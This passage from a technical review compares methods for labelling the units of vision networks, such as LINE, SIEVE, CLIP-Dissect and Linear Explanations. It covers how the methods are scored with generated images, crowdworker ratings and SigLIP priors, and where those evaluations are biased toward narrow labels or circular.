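LINE keeps about half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect on AUC when LINE can only use class names. Its lead on correlation hardly changes, since the language model's new concepts raise its average correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. INVERT does slightly better than LINE on correlation when INVERT can combine up to three listed concepts. These results suggest that the differences come mainly from the score and the number of concepts, and less from the fixed list.

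All the correlations are tiny, however. Oikarinen and Weng reported 0.187 for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with a SigLIP simulator, against 0.033 here, possibly because the two teams converted SigLIP's output into predictions differently. The averages also hide differences between networks:

| Network | LINE, starting list only | LINE | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
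| ResNet18, Places | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50, Places | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

The new concepts help most on the two Places networks, where Describe-and-Dissect does even better. This is probably because ImageNet's class names mostly describe objects and animals, so they are less suited to a network trained on scenes. Describe-and-Dissect doesn't depend on those names because it starts from captions of the images that activate the unit. This is the best evidence in the data that a fixed list can limit a method, though the list here doesn't match the network. However, the correlations vary so much from unit to unit that differences of 0.01 could be due to chance.

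LINE and CoSy also use the same image generator, so LINE's labels might score well because of that generator's quirks. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested this by running LINE's search with a different generator, FLUX. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well ahead of the other methods, and its average correlation barely changed. The shared generator therefore explains little of LINE's lead. But even with a different generator, what LINE searches for is still similar to what CoSy measures.

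### Why generated images favour narrow labels

These tests assume that no control image shows the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues object that some do, so the presence vector is missing labels.

An invented example shows what this does to the scores. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs equally and is less active on everything else. The control set is ImageNet's validation set, in which 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so 5,900 of the 50,000 images show dogs. A generated dog beats all 44,100 other control images and, on average, half of the dogs, which gives "dog" an AUC of

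(44,100 + 2,950)/50,000 = 0.94.

"Poodle" gets the same AUC, because the unit responds to poodles as it does to any other dog. "Animal" scores much lower. If one in five of its generated images shows a dog, and the rest are typical of the control images without dogs, its AUC is only about 0.54. The test can detect a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. If the unit is slightly more active on poodles than on other dogs, "poodle" will score higher than the correct label.

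Switching to a measure that passes the missing-labels test would not solve the problem. With 50 generated images, the IoU for "dog" would be 50/5,950, or less than 0.01, because the unit is also active on 5,900 images of dogs that are not counted as dogs.

LINE's search has the same bias in a stronger form because it maximizes average activation, and the average over a category can't be higher than the average over its most activating part. If images of strawberries produce an average activation of 1.2 and images of cherries 1.0, an equal mix of the two produces 1.1. "Red fruit" would score lower than "strawberry", even if the unit responds to red fruit in general.

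Selecting labels for high activation can also produce odd ones. For one DINOv3 unit, CLIP-Dissect chose "elk" (AUC 0.76), INVERT chose "antelope" (0.78), and LINE chose "longhorned vehicle" (0.95). The images generated from LINE's phrase activated the unit strongly, but a reader learns little about the unit from the phrase.

The same bias makes LINE's results in lower layers harder to interpret. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE was the only method with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer they tested. But a unit that detects stripes could get a high score for "zebra", since pictures of zebras have stripes.

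LINE's summary step partly addresses this by making the language model look for a broader concept that the best ones share. However, LINE ranks the summary against the other concepts by average activation, which works against broad labels. For example, "table-based exercise" scored 0.66, while "weightlifting" scored 1.46. When Zaigrajew and colleagues extended the search to 20 rounds, only about 4% of final labels came from the summary step.

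The scoreboard may be more useful than the summary. Joining the three best concepts raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, which suggests that the single labels left out part of what the units respond to. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not make this their main method because the longer descriptions can be complicated or consist of synonyms, but they recommend that network auditors report the whole scoreboard.

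They also tried removing the labelled object from real photographs with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of a unit labelled "volcano" to almost zero. This is evidence that the volcano activated the unit, but the test can't reveal that a label is too narrow, because removing a poodle would also lower the activation of a unit that responds to all dogs. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the image, so people still had to check the results.

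Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to measure precision. To measure recall, raters or a model would judge whether the text fits existing images that activate the unit. "Poodle" would have high precision but low recall, because most of the activating images show other breeds. Alternatively, a second model could judge every image, including the control images, so that dogs in the control set count as dogs.

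### Filtering listed concepts with generated images

Generated images can also improve labels from a fixed list. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* with a method called SIEVE. They argue that some units have no clear function and that describing them anyway is misleading. SIEVE therefore first checks whether a unit's 99th-percentile activation is far above its median, which suggests that the unit responds strongly to something specific.

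For each unit that passes, SIEVE crops the 20 most activating images to the regions where the unit is active and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks the two concepts on the list that best fit each group, so a polysemantic unit can get several labels. SIEVE then generates images of each concept and measures how often they strongly activate the unit (the activation rate). For one ResNet-18 unit, "Curly Dense Coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "Small Round Beards" only 0.26, so the second label is probably wrong. Both labels are as detailed as many free-text descriptions.

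The table shows the average activation rate for units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of the text | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 45.0% |
| MILAN | free text | 46.1% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | 51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 55.2% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 57.9% |
| SIEVE | Broden | 85.7% |
| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 86.3% |

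SIEVE's labels come from a fixed list, yet images of them activate the units far more reliably than images of either free-text method's descriptions. The choice of list makes little difference, as Broden's 1,200 concepts do almost as well as the 3,000 common words. Like LINE, however, SIEVE is scored on something close to what it selects for, since it rejects concepts whose images don't activate the unit. A label can also have a high activation rate and still be too narrow.

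SIEVE's advantage disappears on the network's output units, where the correct names are known. With common words as the list, the average MPNet similarity between SIEVE's labels and the class names was 0.455, compared with 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect. With Broden, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 0.454 to 0.445.

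## A crowdsourced comparison of list-based and free-text methods

*Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, compares five methods by asking people whether each explanation fits real photographs. Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose concepts from a list, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect write free text. Using real photographs avoids a limitation of generated images, which can only test explanations that an image generator can draw.

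Linear Explanations and INVERT normally combine several concepts, but in this study each gave only one. INVERT's explanation was the name of an ImageNet class or of a broader class. Linear Explanations gave one concept, whose weight doesn't affect a correlation score. All three list-based methods therefore output a one-hot concept vector.

### From ratings to a score

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an explanation with 15 images at a time and selected those in which the concept was present. Their answers form the presence vector, and the explanation's score is the correlation between this vector and the unit's activations. The images could come from anywhere in the activation range, whereas ratings of only the most activating images measure recall alone.

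The study covered 100 units in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Five methods each explained every unit, giving 1,000 pairs of units and explanations. Collecting three ratings for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per pair, or $600,000 in total. Oikarinen and colleagues' final design used 180 images per pair and three raters per image, and cost $2,160 in total. An earlier version, presented at a 2025 workshop, used 90 images and two raters, and cost $720.

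### Choosing informative images

Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample usually misses them. For example, 50 of the 50,000 images belong to the ImageNet class "ground beetle". A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of them, in which case it can't be used to test whether beetles activate the unit.

The correlation is an average over all images. Each image contributes the product of its activation and its concept presence, after both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A few images, typically those that show the concept and strongly activate the unit, make very large contributions. The estimate is least noisy if researchers draw images in proportion to the size of their contribution. They don't know which images contain the concept before the raters have seen them, so SigLIP makes a provisional guess. The chance of drawing image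 x is

q(x) = 0.8 q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 p(x),

where q_SigLIP follows the estimated contributions and p gives every image an equal chance. The second part ensures that raters can still see images SigLIP has overlooked.

This sample contains far too many images of the concept, so each image is weighted by p(x)/q(x) to correct for that. Suppose half of the draws go to the 50 beetle images, so that about 90 of the 180 sampled images show beetles. Each of these gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The estimated share of beetle images is then 90 × 0.002/180 = 0.001, which matches the true share.

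*Beyond Top Activations* reports that this step reduced the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation with 180 images and correct labels, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts that it detected little better than chance, the error stayed at 27%. An unusual free-text description may therefore get a noisier score than a common class name, though the noise doesn't systematically lower the score.

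### Combining ratings that contain mistakes

In a trial on images with known labels, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, such mistakes outnumber the correct labels. With one rater per image, raters would wrongly label about 11,500 of the 50,000 images as ground beetles and correctly label fewer than 40 as ground beetles.

Bayes' rule takes this into account by combining the votes with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. If each rater errs independently 23% of the time, then

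odds after voting = prior odds × (0.77/0.23)^(yes votes − no votes).

The table applies this formula to three raters and three different priors.

| Yes votes | Prior 0.001 | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.997 |

With a prior of 0.05, two yes votes give a probability of only 0.15 that the image contains the concept. Most images don't contain it, so the two raters are more likely to be mistaken than right. A majority vote would count the same two votes as a definite yes.

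*Beyond Top Activations* uses either a prior of 0.05 for every image, so that the presence vector depends only on the raters, or SigLIP's estimate for each image. Combining ratings by Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3, and the two steps together reduced the cost by a factor of about 40.

Scores that use SigLIP's prior combine human and machine judgement, and the prior can outweigh the raters' votes. In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues allow the prior to be as low as 0.001. At that level, even three yes votes raise the probability to only 0.04.

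### Results with and without SigLIP's prior

The table gives the average correlation for each method. "Raters" means the fixed prior of 0.05, and "raters + SigLIP" means SigLIP's prior.

| Method | Output | ResNet-50, raters | ResNet-50, raters + SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters | ViT-B/16, raters + SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | listed concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
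| CLIP-Dissect | listed concept | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | listed concept | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | free text | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column. Based on the raters alone, its lead over both free-text methods was statistically significant on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant on either (p = 0.06 on the ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the transformer).

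The other two list-based methods didn't clearly beat free text in the raters' judgement. Describe-and-Dissect was level with them on the ResNet-50 and slightly ahead of INVERT on the transformer, by less than the margin of error. All three list-based methods scored above both free-text methods only when SigLIP's prior was included, with averages over the two networks of 0.213, 0.146 and 0.132, compared with 0.113 for MAIA and 0.104 for Describe-and-Dissect.

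In the trial with known labels, SigLIP's prior reduced the expected error of the final design from about 25% to about 20%, which is a reason to include it. SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per pair, more than the 540 that the study collected. But that trial used the names of ImageNet classes and broader classes, which SigLIP recognizes well, so it doesn't show that SigLIP also improves the scores of longer or stranger phrases.

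SigLIP's prior might also favour Linear Explanations, which uses a SigLIP model to choose its labels. That can't be the only reason scores rise with this prior, because INVERT's average also rose by more than 60% and its labels don't come from SigLIP. Replacing the prior with one from SigLIP 2, a newer version, didn't change the ranking of methods on any network, but the two models are too closely related for this to rule out this bias.

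The middle of the ranking is unstable. In the 2025 version, with the raters alone, Linear Explanations also came first on the ResNet-50, but Describe-and-Dissect came second at 0.158, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.150.

Describe-and-Dissect had clearly beaten CLIP-Dissect in Bai and colleagues' study, but raters there saw only the top images, so the two results are compatible.

All the averages are low, partly because the raters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.27 for the ResNet-50's explanations and 0.19 for the transformer's. Three of the researchers rated images from the earlier trial and reached 0.77, so more careful raters would help. But some explanations are impossible to rate, such as MAIA's occasional "Undetermined Selectivity", because they don't describe anything that could appear in an image.

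### Agreement with the automatic ranking

Before the human study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored a larger set of methods by simulation with SigLIP. The second and fourth columns of numbers are for versions that combine several listed concepts.

| Method | ResNet-50, one concept or phrase | ResNet-50, several concepts | ViT-B/16, one concept or phrase | ViT-B/16, several concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
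| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.297 | 0.349 |
| Linear Explanations (Label) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.324 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | – | 0.185 | – |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| Network Dissection / Compositional Explanations | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | – | 0.105 | – |
| MAIA | 0.140 | – | 0.150 | – |
| MILAN | 0.092 | – | 0.019 | – |

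Averaged over the two networks, SigLIP ranks the five methods in the human study in the same order as the raters' responses do when combined with SigLIP's prior. On the ResNet-50 alone, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT swap places. Oikarinen and colleagues take this kind of agreement as evidence that SigLIP is a reliable evaluator, but SigLIP helped to produce both rankings. Without the prior, the raters' responses still put Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect first and second on average, but Describe-and-Dissect moves from last place to third. The independent evidence therefore supports SigLIP's choice of the best two methods, but not its ranking of free text below every list-based method.

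Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a test without raters or SigLIP as the judge. For each class in three other image collections, they found the ResNet-50 unit whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit's activation identified images of that class. The table gives the average AUC.

| Classes from | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
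|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations ranked first again, but only by a small margin on Places365. Describe-and-Dissect beat INVERT on that dataset, possibly because INVERT's ImageNet class names are a poor match for scenes. The test may generally favor methods that choose labels from a list, since short labels are easier to match to class names than descriptive phrases are.

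### Why Linear Explanations came first

*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the result to the range of activations each method covers. Linear Explanations fits the whole range, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus on the images that activate a unit most, which can make their descriptions too specific. The quality of their descriptions also varies more from unit to unit. MAIA sometimes gave the best explanation of any method, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 unit, but it missed the right concept for other units.

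This account is plausible, but the five methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | Output | How it judges fit | Main evidence | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | listed concept | prediction error and correlation | images across the whole range | SigLIP |
| CLIP-Dissect | listed concept | mutual information | top 100 images | CLIP |
| INVERT | listed concept | AUC | all images, with human labels | none |
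| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | activation on generated images | top images | BLIP, Llama 3.1, Stable Diffusion |
| MAIA | free text | the agent's own judgement | top images and its own experiments | GPT-4o |

No two rows differ only in output. INVERT also complicates the explanation because its AUC uses every image, although it depends only on the ranking of their activations, not the size.

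INVERT and the label-based version of Linear Explanations both use human labels and choose from ImageNet's classes and broader classes, so they differ mainly in how they judge fit. On the transformer, the label-based version's automatic score was twice INVERT's (0.270 against 0.134), which supports the researchers' account. On the ResNet-50, it was slightly lower (0.179 against 0.187), so the winning version's lead there must come largely from its longer list or its use of SigLIP. Part of that lead could be circular because SigLIP also produced the scores.

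The choice of units may also have disadvantaged free text. Oikarinen and colleagues expect the methods that use language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because these more often represent a single concept and so have more informative top images. They also warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge.

In another respect, the design favoured free text. One ResNet-50 unit is active on both trains and invertebrates. MAIA could name both, while the list-based methods could name only one concept.

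### Longer explanations from the same list

The automatic test includes comparisons in which mainly the form of the output changes, but they compare one listed concept with several. Linear Explanations with SigLIP gained 0.136 on the ResNet-50 when it could use more than one concept (4.7 on average). That is more than the 0.088 gap between its single-concept version and the best free-text method. On the transformer, where it used only 1.8 concepts on average, it gained 0.052.

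Longer explanations don't always score higher. INVERT's three-concept formulas scored higher than its single labels on the ResNet-50 but lower on the transformer. INVERT searches for the highest AUC, so a longer formula can have a higher AUC and still predict the activations less well. The three-concept formulas of Compositional Explanations scored less than 0.02 higher than Network Dissection's labels on both networks.

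The raters didn't judge any of these longer explanations. Each concept in a weighted sum needs its own labels, so rating a sum of five concepts would cost about five times as much as rating one. A free-text description that names several things needs only one question per image, but the answer can't show which of them activates the unit most.

Neither the human study nor the automatic test compares a listed label with free text while holding everything else constant. A controlled test could give a language model the same images from across a unit's activation range twice, asking it once to write a description and once to choose from a list, and score both answers by correlation.
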